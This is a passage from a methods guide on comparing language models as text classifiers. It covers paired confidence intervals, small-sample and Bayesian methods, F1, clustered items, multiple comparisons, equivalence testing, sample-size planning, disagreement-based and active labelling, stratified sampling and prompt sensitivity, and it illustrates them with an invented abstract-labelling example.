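Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test for a difference between models. For A and B, whose separate standard errors are 2.3 and 2.5 points, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 1.96 × (2.3 + 2.5), or about 9.3 points. If the models had labelled two different random samples, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.3² + 2.5²), or 3.4 points, and a gap of 6.6 points would be significant. With the paired formula, about 4.8 points is enough. Intervals that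 do not overlap do show a significant difference, but as *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to household health surveys, warns, the difference can also be significant when they overlap.

The unpaired interval for A's lead runs from −4.6 to +8.6 points, about 40% wider than the paired one. Pairing helps because the models often misclassify the same abstracts. A and B are both wrong on 14 abstracts; if their errors were unrelated, we would expect only three or four. A sample with unusually many hard abstracts lowers both scores but changes the gap little. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision, since the team already has the answers it needs.

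Readers of a published study can calculate the standard error of the gap between two models only if the study includes item-by-item results. If it reports only totals, they can use Wang's rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the standard error of the gap is about the same as that of one model's score. For A and B, the rule gives 2.3 points, close to the true 2.4. For Gemini and Grok, it gives 1.3 points when the true figure is 0.9, so it can overstate the standard error for models that make nearly the same mistakes.

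### When the sample is small

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. The average of only a few results may not follow one. In the extreme case, a model that gets 20 out of 20 items right has a standard error of zero, so its interval contains only 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals fail. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, using a known true accuracy for the model, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval missed the true accuracy 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. It missed more often on smaller tests.

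The bootstrap did no better. It redraws the items at random, with repeats, thousands of times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Bowyer and colleagues redrew each sample 10,000 times, but more redraws would not have helped. If a model answers all 20 items correctly, every redraw also has 20 correct answers, so the range has no width.

For a single model, they recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistics packages include, or a simple Bayesian interval. Both give an accuracy range of about 84% to 100% for the model that labelled 20 out of 20 items correctly.

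For two models on the same items, they propose a Bayesian method that starts from 10,000 random guesses at each model's accuracy and the correlation between the models. The software weights each guess by how well it predicts the four counts (162 both right, 14 only A right, 10 only B right and 14 both wrong in the invented example) and takes the interval from the weighted guesses. They also consider it reasonable to use a simpler Bayesian method that ignores the pairing. In their paired simulations with few questions, every non-Bayesian method they tested fell well short of its stated confidence level, but they did not test all such methods. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* cites simulations in which Tango's interval was among the best for paired proportions. For A and B, Tango's interval runs from −3.0 to +7.1 points, which is nearly the same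 as the simple interval.

Miller recommends using the central limit theorem to calculate confidence intervals and considers the bootstrap mostly unnecessary, while Bowyer and colleagues argue against using the theorem below a few hundred items. Miller says the theorem needs a large number of questions, but applies it to a coding test with only 164. At 200 abstracts and accuracies near 87%, the choice of method moves the ends of the interval by a few tenths of a percentage point. The choice matters a lot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's test, which has only ten incidents. Even if its rival were never right alone, a model would have to be right alone on at least six of them for the exact McNemar test to give a p-value below 0.05.

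Bayesian methods also give the probability that one model is better, which is closer to what a team choosing a model wants to know. In a simple version that starts with no preference among the four outcomes, A has a 79% chance of being more accurate than B on further abstracts. That figure is slightly too high, because the team singled out A for coming top of five. The p-value of 0.54 and the 79% chance are based on the same counts, 14 and 10, and neither is a reason to ignore the other.

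### F1 and other scores that are not averages

F1 exists only for a whole sample. A single abstract has no F1, so there are no item-by-item differences to average, and the paired formula does not apply. Bowyer and colleagues derive an approximate standard error for one model's F1:

standard error of F1 = √(F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN))

This gives a standard error of 0.061 for A's F1 and 0.051 for B's, more than twice the standard errors of their accuracies. The denominators are only 76 and 100, because F1 ignores true negatives.

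The formula again gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues prefer to add 1 to each of the four counts (TP, FP, FN and TN), draw 2,000 random sets of proportions consistent with them, and compute F1 for each set. The interval is the middle 95% of those F1 values.

Comparing two models on F1 requires joint counts, such as how many safety abstracts both models found and how many only B found. In the invented data, B flags everything that A flags, so the joint counts are known. The same kind of approximation then gives B a lead of 0.036, with a 95% interval from about −0.07 to +0.15. This interval includes zero, so B's lead on F1 is no more certain than A's lead on accuracy.

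The team can get a p-value by shuffling. For each abstract, a program swaps A's and B's labels with a probability of one half, then recomputes both F1 scores over all the abstracts. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the gap between the scores was at least as large as the original gap.

### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far treat 200 abstracts as 200 separate pieces of evidence. That is wrong when items are related, like several news reports of one incident, successive sections of one law, or dozens of codebook questions about one paper. A model that misreads the law will probably mislabel several of its sections.

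If the sample of 200 were 100 abstracts, each included twice, the counts would still be 14 and 10, but the evidence would be only 7 and 5 out of 100. The true standard error would be 3.5 points, while the simple formula would still give 2.4.

Miller's remedy is to add up the differences within each group before squaring them:

clustered standard error = √(sum over groups of (sum within the group of (*d* − gap))²) / *n*

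If one model does better throughout a group, the differences in that group add up to a large total, which makes the standard error large. If the differences within groups cancel out, the correction barely changes the standard error. For the copied abstracts, the formula gives the correct standard error of 3.5 points.

The correction can be large. In Miller's results for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the simple one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger. The effect on the gap between two models may be smaller than on a single score, because subtracting one score from the other removes the difficulty that a passage poses for both.

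This formula is also unreliable when there are few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the only accurate method was a Bayesian model that gives each group its own difficulty. A team that expects groups in its material can avoid the problem by drawing only one item from each group.

A model's repeated answers to the same abstract also form a group. Running a model five times on 200 abstracts produces 1,000 answers, but a program that counts them as 1,000 independent items will report far too small a standard error.

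### Noise from the items and noise from the answers

Repeated answers are useful for a different purpose. A language model may label the same abstract differently on different runs, so part of any gap comes from the answers it happened to give. Wang splits the variance of a gap accordingly:

total variance = variance of the expected difference across items + average variance of the answers on a given item

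Suppose A labels a certain abstract correctly nine times in ten and B six times in ten. The expected difference between their scores on that abstract is 0.3. The item noise is the variation in this expected difference from abstract to abstract. On any one run, the actual difference can be +1, 0 or −1, and its variation from run to run is the answer noise. For this abstract, the variance of the answer noise is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.33.

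If *D* is the item part, *P* the answer part, and *K* the number of answers that the team averages for each item, then

standard error = √((*D* + *P*/*K*) / *n*)

When *K* is 1, this is the ordinary paired standard error, so a team that runs each model once has already allowed for both kinds of noise. Extra runs reduce only the answer noise. If answer noise made up half the variance for A and B, averaging over unlimited runs would lower the standard error from 2.4 to 1.7 points, and the interval would still include zero.

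On the tests Wang studied, mostly coding and mathematics, answer noise was usually the larger part. HumanEval, a coding test, has 164 problems. Two models that each solve about half of them must differ by 11 points for a significant result in an unpaired comparison, by 8 points in a paired one, and by 2 to 4 points in a paired one that averages many answers to each problem. The section on repeated runs covers whether short classification labels vary as much.

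Some researchers rerun a test on the same items and report the spread of the scores as their error bar. This spread includes the answer noise but leaves out the item noise, so a model that gives the same answers on every run would have an error bar of zero. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line skills with fewer than 100 tasks, for calculating its error bars this way.

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but it does not make the comparison more precise. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions, which gives an item variance of 1/12 and an answer variance of 1/6. At temperature zero, the answer variance vanishes but the item variance rises to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, and extra runs can no longer reduce it. Wang found the same pattern in real data from the coding test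 CRUXEval, where temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 divided the noise differently but gave similar totals. A team that will run its pipeline at temperature zero should still test at zero.

Averaging answers estimates the accuracy of a single run, which suits a pipeline that labels each item once. If the pipeline will take a majority vote, as the Karelian study did, the team should score the vote. Wang gives the example of two models that are right 60% and 61% of the time on every question. With enough runs, the second would measurably outperform the first on average, but both would score 100% if enough answers were put to a majority vote.

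### Ten comparisons among five models

Five candidates make ten pairs. If all five were equally accurate and the team tested every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm could approach 40%. Holm's correction keeps that chance at or below 5%. The team sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by 10, the next by 9, and so on, until the largest is multiplied by 1. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the team raises it to match. A lead counts as significant only if its adjusted value is below 0.05.

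In the invented example, the widest gap is the eight abstracts between A and E. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if A and E had only eight discordant abstracts, all favouring A. The exact p-value would then be 0.008, or 0.08 after multiplying by ten to correct for the ten pairs. Every other gap is smaller, so no pair among the five can be significant on the exact test after correction, whatever the item-by-item results. More realistically, if A and E differed on 24 abstracts, as A and B do, the split would be 16 to 8 and the p-value 0.15 before correction.

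The test that CSET and MIT ran for their governance map compared five models on only six documents, so it could hardly have shown that one model's lead was larger than chance. Even if one model beat another on all six documents, a test that counts each document once would give a p-value of 0.03, which rises to 0.31 after correcting for the ten pairs of models.

The size of the correction depends on which tests the team counts. Ali and colleagues corrected for the four pairs in the table above, which raised the p-value for Gemini and Grok from 0.035 to 0.104. But those two are the best and worst of five language models, which form ten pairs. If their p-value were the smallest of the ten, correcting for all ten pairs would raise it to 0.35, even though the counts of 17 and 6 stay the same. The team should therefore list the comparisons it cares about before it sees any scores. If it only wants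 to know whether any of four new models beats the one it already uses, it has to correct for only four tests.

When models differ enough, significance tests corrected for multiple comparisons can separate them into groups, even if they can't rank every model. *DRBENCHER* (2026) tested six models on 268 questions that require finding facts and calculating with them. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 20.1%, but its leads over Gemini Flash (18.4%) and Llama 4 Maverick (17.9%) were not significant. All three beat Qwen3 and Mistral Small with p-values below 0.001, so those differences would still be significant after a correction for all 15 pairs.

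Even very large tests can fail to separate models with neighbouring ranks. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine older models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs, though each would have been significant if tested alone. The analysis was unpaired because only total scores were public, and a paired analysis might well have found more of the gaps significant.

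The *evalci* paper introduces a free Python library that runs these tests. The user supplies a table with one row for each item and model, and the library returns the gap, an interval and a p-value. It can also correct for comparing every pair of models and resample whole groups of items. Two of its methods are questionable for small samples. It computes intervals for gaps with the bootstrap, and Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals too narrow. For McNemar's test, it uses the exact version below 25 discordant items and the continuity-corrected version above that, and Fagerland and colleagues advise against both. The library's tests also require a score for each item, which F1 does not provide. Bowyer and colleagues have released their own library for the Bayesian intervals, and Fagerland and colleagues show how to compute the mid-p test in Excel.

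Holm's correction protects a team from publishing a false claim that one model beats another. It matters less for choosing a model, because the team has to use one whether or not any lead is significant.

### A gap that is not significant is not a tie

A high p-value can mean that two models are about equally good, or that the sample is too small to show which is better. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls confusing the two one of the most widespread misreadings in science. A's interval of −2.8 to +6.8 points includes differences large enough to matter.

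Showing that two models are practically equal requires an equivalence test. The team first sets a margin, the largest gap it would ignore. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that A is better by more than the margin and one to rule out that B is. The team can do both by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error.

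For A and B, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −2.0 to +6.0 points. The team cannot call the models equivalent with a margin of three points, or even five, and it also cannot call them different. The next section covers how many more labels the team would need to settle the question.

A lead can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. The 90% interval for Gemini's lead over Grok runs from 0.6 to 3.5 points. Taken on its own, that lead is significant, but a team that considers differences of less than four points unimportant could treat the two models as interchangeable.

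Ali and colleagues conclude from their p-value of 0.47 that the support vector machine is a defensible and far cheaper alternative to XLM-RoBERTa. The 90% interval for XLM-RoBERTa's lead is −1.2 to +3.8 points, so the conclusion holds for a clinic that would accept sending up to four more patients in a hundred to the wrong specialist, but not for one that would accept only two.

Choosing the margin is the hard part, as *Replication of null results* notes. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing it on the smallest effect of interest and fixing it in advance, since anyone who has seen the interval can pick a margin that contains it. An annotation team can base the margin on how it will use the labels. If mislabelling another 2% of abstracts would not change any conclusion in its analysis, two points is a reasonable margin. When one model is much cheaper, the team needs to rule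 out only that the cheaper model is worse by more than the margin.

Even models proven equally accurate may not be interchangeable. In the invented example, B is right on all ten discordant safety abstracts (exact p = 0.002), and A is right on all 14 of the other discordant abstracts (exact p = 0.0001). A and B therefore differ clearly in both recall and specificity, however close their accuracies are.

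## How many labelled items are needed, and which ones?

The 200 abstracts in the invented example are too few to show whether Model A is more accurate than Model B. If A's true lead is two percentage points, the team would need about 2,350 abstracts for a good chance of confirming it. But most of them would not need labels, because an abstract on which both models give the same answer cannot change the gap in accuracy.

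### The sample size for a paired comparison

The calculation uses *g*, the smallest gap the team wants to be able to detect, and *q*, the share of discordant items, which only one of the two models gets right. The team also chooses the power, which is the probability of a significant result when the true gap is *g*. Most researchers aim for 80%.

The standard formula for McNemar's test appears, for example, in *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, the protocol of a dental trial. For 80% power at the 5% level it is

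*n* = (1.96√*q* + 0.84√(*q* − *g*²))² / *g*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A and B are discordant on 24 of 200 abstracts, so *q* is 0.12. For a gap of 0.02, the formula gives about 2,350 abstracts.

| Gap to detect | Items needed, 12% discordant | Items needed, 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,350 | 3,920 |
| 5 points | 375 | 625 |
| 10 points | 92 | 155 |

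Halving the accuracy gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of labelled items needed to detect it. For a given gap, the number also rises with the share of items that only one model gets right, because each such item moves the measured gap up or down and so adds noise.

The team should set *g* to the smallest gap that would change its choice of model, rather than the gap it observed. A's two-point lead is very uncertain, so a sample size based on it would be too.

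With only two categories, the team can find *q* before labelling any items. When the two models give different labels, exactly one of them is right, so the team can run both models and count the items on which they differ. With more categories, both models can be wrong in different ways, so the count gives only an upper limit on *q*. A team that has not run the models yet can use the limits in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*. These put *q* between the gap in accuracy and the value *q* would have if the two models' errors were unrelated. For accuracies of 88% and 86%, that means between 2% and 23%.

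Real pairs of models fall across much of that range. In the Bangla study of patients' symptoms, the discordant share ran from 4% for two language models to 13% for two trained classifiers. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* found that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 pro, both now old, gave different answers to 64 of 321 medical exam questions (20%).

Other choices also change the number of items needed. The formula assumes the ordinary version of McNemar's test. In simulations by Fagerland and colleagues, the mid-p version needed at most three more matched pairs for the same power, while the exact version needed considerably more. A team that corrects for all ten pairwise comparisons among five models would need about 4,000 items instead of 2,350. A team that only wants to show that a cheaper model is no more than two points worse would need about 1,850 if the two models in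 fact perform equally well.

Averaging several answers per item can help when a model's answers vary a lot between runs. In one example from Miller, going from one answer per question to ten cut the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

### What 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 items can resolve

The same formula can be solved for the smallest gap that a sample of a given size can detect with 80% power. The last column of the table shows the chance that a model that is truly two points better gets the higher score, which is easier than detecting the gap.

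| Labelled items | Smallest detectable gap, 12% discordant | Smallest detectable gap, 20% discordant | Chance that a model two points better scores higher (12% discordant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | none | 36% |
| 50 | none | 17 points | 58% |
| 200 | 6.8 points | 8.8 points | 76% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 4.0 points | 96% |

"None" means that even if one model were right on every discordant item, the test would have less than an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten items are enough to reveal a model that does not work at all but too few to rank two good ones, because with a true gap of two points, the most likely result is a tie.

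A sample of 200 is still worth having, as the last column shows. If A's true accuracy is two points higher than B's, the team has only a 13% chance of a significant result, but A will score higher about three times in four. B will score higher about 18% of the time, and the two will tie the rest of the time. Choosing B would lower the team's accuracy by two points. A team that has to pick one model anyway may find those odds good enough.

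Published work shows the same problem with small samples. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, compared ways of choosing which frames of a long video a model sees before answering a question. The full test had 900 questions, but researchers in this field often use about 200. Of 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions, 35.8% reversed the direction of the effect found on all 900. The smallest detectable gap at 200 questions was between 8.3 and 10.4 points, but papers in the field typically report gains of one to five. One combination led by 6.5 points on the first 200 questions and by 1.7 on all 900. Lin had used those first 200 to develop the system, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

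Carefully choosing a small sample has limited benefit. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested methods that pick a few items from a large benchmark so as to preserve the ranking of models. They called a ranking of two models reliable if it matched the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. With ten items, no method could reliably rank models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. With 25 items, about half of the comparisons among models of the same size were unreliable. Distinguishing similar models often took 250 items, and a random sample of that size did about as well. These methods also need other models' results on the full, labelled benchmark, which a team with a new collection does not have.

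### Labelling only the disagreements

When A and B give an abstract the same label, it affects both scores equally, whatever the true label is. The team can therefore run both models on a large set of abstracts and ask people to label only those on which the models disagree.

If models A and B disagree on 12% of 2,000 abstracts, only those abstracts, about 240, need labels to measure the accuracy gap. The gap is the number that only A gets right minus the number that only B gets right, divided by 2,000. Labelling all 2,000 would give exactly the same gap, and the same standard error, because the paired formula for the error uses only those two counts and the total. Detecting a two-point gap takes 2,350 abstracts at 12% disagreement, of which about 280 need labels, and 3,920 at 20% disagreement, of which about 785 need labels.

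The team could have run A and B on about 1,670 abstracts and used its labels on the 200 or so where they differed. The standard error of the gap would have been about 0.85 points instead of 2.4, and a two-point lead would have been significant. The extra cost would have been that of running two models on 1,470 more abstracts, which is usually small compared with the cost of human coding.

In 108 comparisons of classifiers from nine datasets, *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) found that labelling only the items on which the classifiers disagreed was always enough to identify the most accurate one. It was never enough when the score also penalised errors more heavily the more confident the classifier was. Two classifiers can give an item the same wrong label with different confidence, so items on which they agree can also affect that score. This matters to a team that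 plans to accept a model's confident labels and send the rest to a person.

Comparing more models means labelling more items, since an item can go unlabelled only if all the models agree on it. Suppose there are five models and two categories, and every pair of models disagrees on 12% of items. An item that splits the models four to one produces four disagreeing pairs, and a three-to-two split produces six. The disagreements across all ten pairs add up to 120% of the number of items, so the models must split on between 20% and 30% of items. For a set of 2,000 abstracts, 400 to 600 would need labels.

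### What the disagreements leave out

Labels for the disagreements alone do not give either model's accuracy. In the invented example, A is right on 14 of the 24 discordant abstracts (58%) and B on 10 (42%), while their accuracies on the whole sample are 88% and 86%. To recover those, the team also needs a random sample of the abstracts on which the models agree. It then weights the two groups by their size:

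accuracy of A = 0.12 × 0.58 + 0.88 × 0.92 = 0.88

where 0.92 is the share of agreed abstracts that both models get right (162 of 176).

Recall is also missing, because nobody knows how many safety papers both models overlooked. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, used assumptions to estimate recall when replacing a model that checks heart recordings for an irregular rhythm. The old and new models disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labelled only those. Musgrove and colleagues took the old model's recall and specificity, and the prevalence of the condition, from an earlier study. This gave the new model an estimated recall of 99.1% and specificity of 87.5%. On a second, fully labelled set, the figures were 99.1% and 88.9%. The results are impressively close, but this may be partly luck, because the old model's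 specificity was 81.4% on the second set and they had assumed 72.7%.

Models are even harder to compare by F1, because items on which they agree can change which one scores higher. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten items. The first classifier flags six items, and the second flags only three of those six. Of the three items that only the first flags, one is a true case. Suppose three of the other seven items are also true cases. If neither classifier flags those three, the first has an F1 of 0.20 and the second has 0. If both classifiers flag them, the first has 0.80 and the second has 0.86.

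Their formula also shows how many more labels are needed to tell which model has the higher F1. In the invented example, B flags 24 abstracts that A does not, and 10 of them are about safety. Both models flag another 36. Given the 24 labels, A could have the higher F1 only if at least 33 of those 36 are about safety. The team can label the 36 in random order and stop once it finds four that are not about safety, because B must then have the higher F1. In the invented data, 10 of the 36 are not about safety, so this would take about 13 more labels on average. The team would then know which model has the higher F1 on all 200 abstracts after labelling about 37 of them.

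Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tried this on 3,200 pairs of classifiers, each pair with a batch of 500 items. One classifier in each pair used a method from quantum computing, and the other was conventional. Labelling the items on which the two disagreed took about 55 labels on average. Determining exactly which had the higher F1 took 121, and finding a classifier guaranteed to be within 0.01 of the better one took 75. The guarantee covers only the batch, so a confidence interval is still needed to judge whether the winner would also lead on other items.

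### Select-LLM: choosing the next item to label

With many candidate models, a disagreement between two that are already far behind is hardly worth a label. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) proposes Select-LLM, a method that uses each label to decide which item to label next.

Every candidate first answers every item in the pool, and each starts with the same probability of being the best. With five models, that is 0.2 each. The method then looks for the item on which the likely winners disagree most. For classification, this is the item with the highest value of

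disagreement = 1 − sum over all pairs (*j*, *k*) of *p*ⱼ × *p*ₖ × *s*ⱼₖ

where *p*ⱼ is model *j*'s current probability of being the best, and *s*ⱼₖ is 1 if models *j* and *k* give the same label and 0 if they do not. (The sum includes each model paired with itself.) The result is the chance that two models drawn at random, according to their probabilities, give different labels. At the start, an item that splits the five models three to two scores 0.48, a four-to-one split scores 0.32, and an item on which all agree scores 0. The method therefore begins with a three-to-two split.

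A person labels that item. The method then multiplies each model's probability by e^(*s*/τ), where *s* is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The constant τ sets how much a single label counts. Suppose τ is set so that a right answer multiplies a model's probability by 1.5 before rescaling. If the three models in the majority were right, they rise from 0.20 to 0.23 each and the other two fall to 0.15 each. The next item is the one that splits these new probabilities most evenly. The process repeats until the labelling budget runs out, and the team then chooses the model with the highest probability.

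Setting τ requires no human labels. The method tries different values of τ by running the whole procedure with each model's true score replaced by how closely its answers resemble those of the other models, and keeps the value that works best. For text generation, *s* can be any similarity measure between 0 and 1, so the method also works for summaries and translations.

### How well it worked

Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on 23 datasets with 156 models in all. In each of 1,000 runs per dataset, they drew between 200 and 1,000 items and let each selection method choose from them one by one. They recorded how often each method had found the model that was best on all the items drawn.

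The five rival methods were random sampling, two methods that choose items by disagreement among the models without tracking which models are ahead, and two that choose items to estimate the models' errors more precisely. Select-LLM needed fewer labels than the strongest rival on every dataset. The reduction ranged from 14.9% on Russian-to-English translation to 81.8% on one version of a news summarisation task. The strongest rival was never random sampling, and on 17 of the 23 datasets it was a simple rule that picks the items on which the models agree least. A team that doesn't want to implement Select-LLM could get part of the benefit from that rule.

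The dataset closest to ordinary annotation work was IMDb, where the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. On it, Select-LLM found a model within 1% of the best with 59% fewer labels than the strongest competing method. With enough labels to have a 90% chance of finding the best model, it chose a model within 0.4% of the best in 95% of the draws. With the same number of labels on randomly chosen items, the chosen model was within 5.4%.

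Stopping early was riskier on some other tasks. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the corresponding figure was 14.4% for Select-LLM at the point where it had a 70% chance of having found the best model, compared with only 2.4% for random sampling. A team using Select-LLM on new material could not tell how risky it was to stop early, because it would not know which model was truly best and the method has no rule for when to stop.

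All the tests also used existing benchmarks, with model answers that others had collected and reference labels treated as reliable. Many of the tasks were question answering or translation rather than sorting documents. The method may save less labelling when the candidates are a few strong models that perform almost equally well, or when the coders make mistakes on the difficult items it selects.

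A related method, CODA, did badly on rare categories. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which starts by treating the candidates' combined vote as a provisional answer key. It beat earlier methods on 18 of 26 tasks, and more than half the time it found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels. But on two text tasks with unbalanced categories, over the first 100 labels, its losses from choosing the wrong model were 2.3 and 6.1 times those of random sampling. On one of these tasks, it settled on a model that gave every item the same label. That kind of failure is a concern for a team looking for a category that makes up 4% of its collection.

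For two or three candidates, labelling a random sample of the items they disagree on is simpler than using a method like Select-LLM, needs nearly as few labels, and gives an estimate of the gap between candidates with a valid confidence interval. Methods like Select-LLM make more sense with dozens of candidates.

### Why chosen items give the wrong accuracy

Items chosen for disagreement are harder than average, so scores on them understate the models' overall accuracy. When five models split three to two on a two-category item, either two or three of them are right. Their average accuracy on such items must therefore be between 40% and 60%, even if all five are 95% accurate on the whole collection.

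Reweighting can correct this if the method picks items at random with known probabilities. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) uses reweighting for items that arrive one at a time. Its method gives each new item a probability of being labelled, which is higher when the models most likely to be best disagree. If the item is labelled, the method divides its error by that probability, so an item that had a one-in-20 chance of being labelled counts 20 times. The heavily weighted items make the estimates unstable at first, which Kay and colleagues give as a reason why older methods of this type needed so many labels.

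Weighting items by the inverse of their selection probability can't correct Select-LLM's scores, because Select-LLM always takes the item with the most disagreement and every other item has zero probability of selection at that step. Turrin and colleagues' method leaves items unlabelled when all the models agree, so its weights can correct the estimated accuracy gaps between models but not the estimates of each model's accuracy. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods for estimating one model's error from few labels, which is a different goal from choosing among models. A team that picks its model with actively chosen items needs a separate, randomly drawn test set to measure that model's accuracy.

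### Rare categories

A random sample contains few examples of a rare category. If 4% of a collection is about AI safety, 200 random abstracts will include about eight safety papers, and each one a model misses lowers its recall by about 12 points. Getting 40 safety papers, as in the invented sample, would require labelling about 1,000 random abstracts. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes the same problem with random sampling in fields such as fraud detection, where the cases of interest can be far rarer than 4%.

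Stratified sampling divides the collection into groups, called strata, that differ in how common the category is likely to be. People label a random sample from each stratum, and the team weights the results by the size of the strata. If stratum *h* makes up a share *W*ₕ of the collection, and a share *x*ₕ of its *n*ₕ labelled items belong to the category, then

prevalence = sum of *W*ₕ*x*ₕ

standard error = √(sum of *W*ₕ²*x*ₕ(1 − *x*ₕ)/*n*ₕ)

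Suppose the team has 10,000 abstracts, 400 of them about safety, and divides them into two strata, those Model B flags and those it doesn't. With the recall and specificity from the invented example, B flags 1,800 abstracts, 360 of them about safety. The other 8,200 contain the remaining 40. The team labels 100 abstracts from each stratum.

| Invented data | Random sample of 200 | 100 flagged and 100 unflagged |
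|---|---|---|
| Safety papers expected in the sample | 8 | 20 or 21 |
| Standard error of the prevalence | 1.4 points | 0.9 points |

A random sample would need about 450 labels to match the stratified one. Four out of five of B's flags are wrong here, but this does not bias the estimate. As *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains, a poor classifier only makes stratified sampling less efficient, because people still label every sampled item.

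Without the weights, the estimated share of safety papers would be about 10% instead of 4%, and B's estimated recall would be about 98% instead of 90%.

Recall remains hard to measure even with strata. Each of the 100 labelled abstracts that B did not flag represents 82 in the collection. If none of the 100 is about safety, B's estimated recall is 100%, and if one is, the estimate drops to about 81%. B's true recall is 90%. The team can make the estimate more precise by labelling more of the unflagged abstracts, or by making a separate stratum of those that at least one other candidate flagged, where most of B's misses are likely to be.

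Labelling only the abstracts that at least one candidate flagged requires fewer labels and still shows which model finds more safety papers, but it makes every model's recall look too high. In the invented sample of 200, A and B together flag 36 of the 40 safety abstracts. Measured against those 36, A's recall would be 0.72 instead of the true 0.65, and B's would be 1.00 instead of 0.90.

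## How far does the ranking depend on the prompt and on repeated runs?

Labelling more items makes a comparison more precise, but only for the prompt that the team used. In the invented example, Model A led Model B by four abstracts with one set of instructions. If a colleague had worded the same codebook differently, both models might have given some abstracts other labels. Some labels might also have changed if the team had run the same prompt again.

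### How rewording changes the labels

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the whole prompt. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, explain that rewording the prompt therefore matters mostly for borderline items. If a model gives the label "safety" a probability of 99%, a new wording will hardly ever change the answer, but at 51% a tiny shift in probability is enough to change it.

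Rewording the prompt can change what the category includes. For example, "Is this paper about AI safety?" covers more papers than "Is AI safety the main aim of this paper?" Rewording can also make a model more or less likely to answer yes, as Sanghera and colleagues' screening prompts did. Details unrelated to the category can have this effect too. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Asking for a confidence score raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points on average, and sending six tweets per request instead of one lowered it by 5.9 points.

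The prompt also affects how often a model returns a usable answer. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) tested three models from 2023 with up to 16 prompts on each of four tasks. One task was to judge how a tweet responds to a rumour in another tweet. On this task, the small model Falcon 7B gave a usable answer 72% of the time when asked for a label and 17% when asked for numerical scores.

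### A shared shift or a new order

If a new prompt lowers every model's score by five points, the team should go back to the old prompt, but its choice of model stays the same. The choice changes only when a prompt helps one model more than another. The table adds two prompts to the invented example.

| Invented data, correct out of 200 | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 (the original) | 176 | 172 | 4 |
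| Prompt 2 | 170 | 166 | 4 |
| Prompt 3 | 171 | 175 | −4 |
| Average | 172.3 | 171.0 | 1.3 |

Prompt 2 lowers both scores by six, so the gap stays the same. With Prompt 3, A labels five fewer abstracts correctly and B labels three more, which puts B ahead. This could happen if Prompt 3 included an instruction to flag only papers whose main aim is safety. B would raise fewer false alarms, while A, which already flags too few papers, would miss more. When the effect of a prompt depends on the model, statisticians call it an interaction between model and prompt.

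In real data, the same prompt change often affects models differently. Batching tweets raised the share labelled as hate speech in three of Reiter and colleagues' seven models and lowered it in the other four. In the rumour task, ChatGPT beat Google's PaLM 2 when the models were asked to explain their answers, with 63.7% of usable answers correct against 60.0%. Without explanations, PaLM 2 led by 62.6% to 59.6%. McLaren and colleagues' persona prompt helped one model and hurt another.

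### Studies that found large effects

In 2024, Sclar and co-authors changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and separators, and found that one older model's accuracy ranged from 3.6% to 80.4%.

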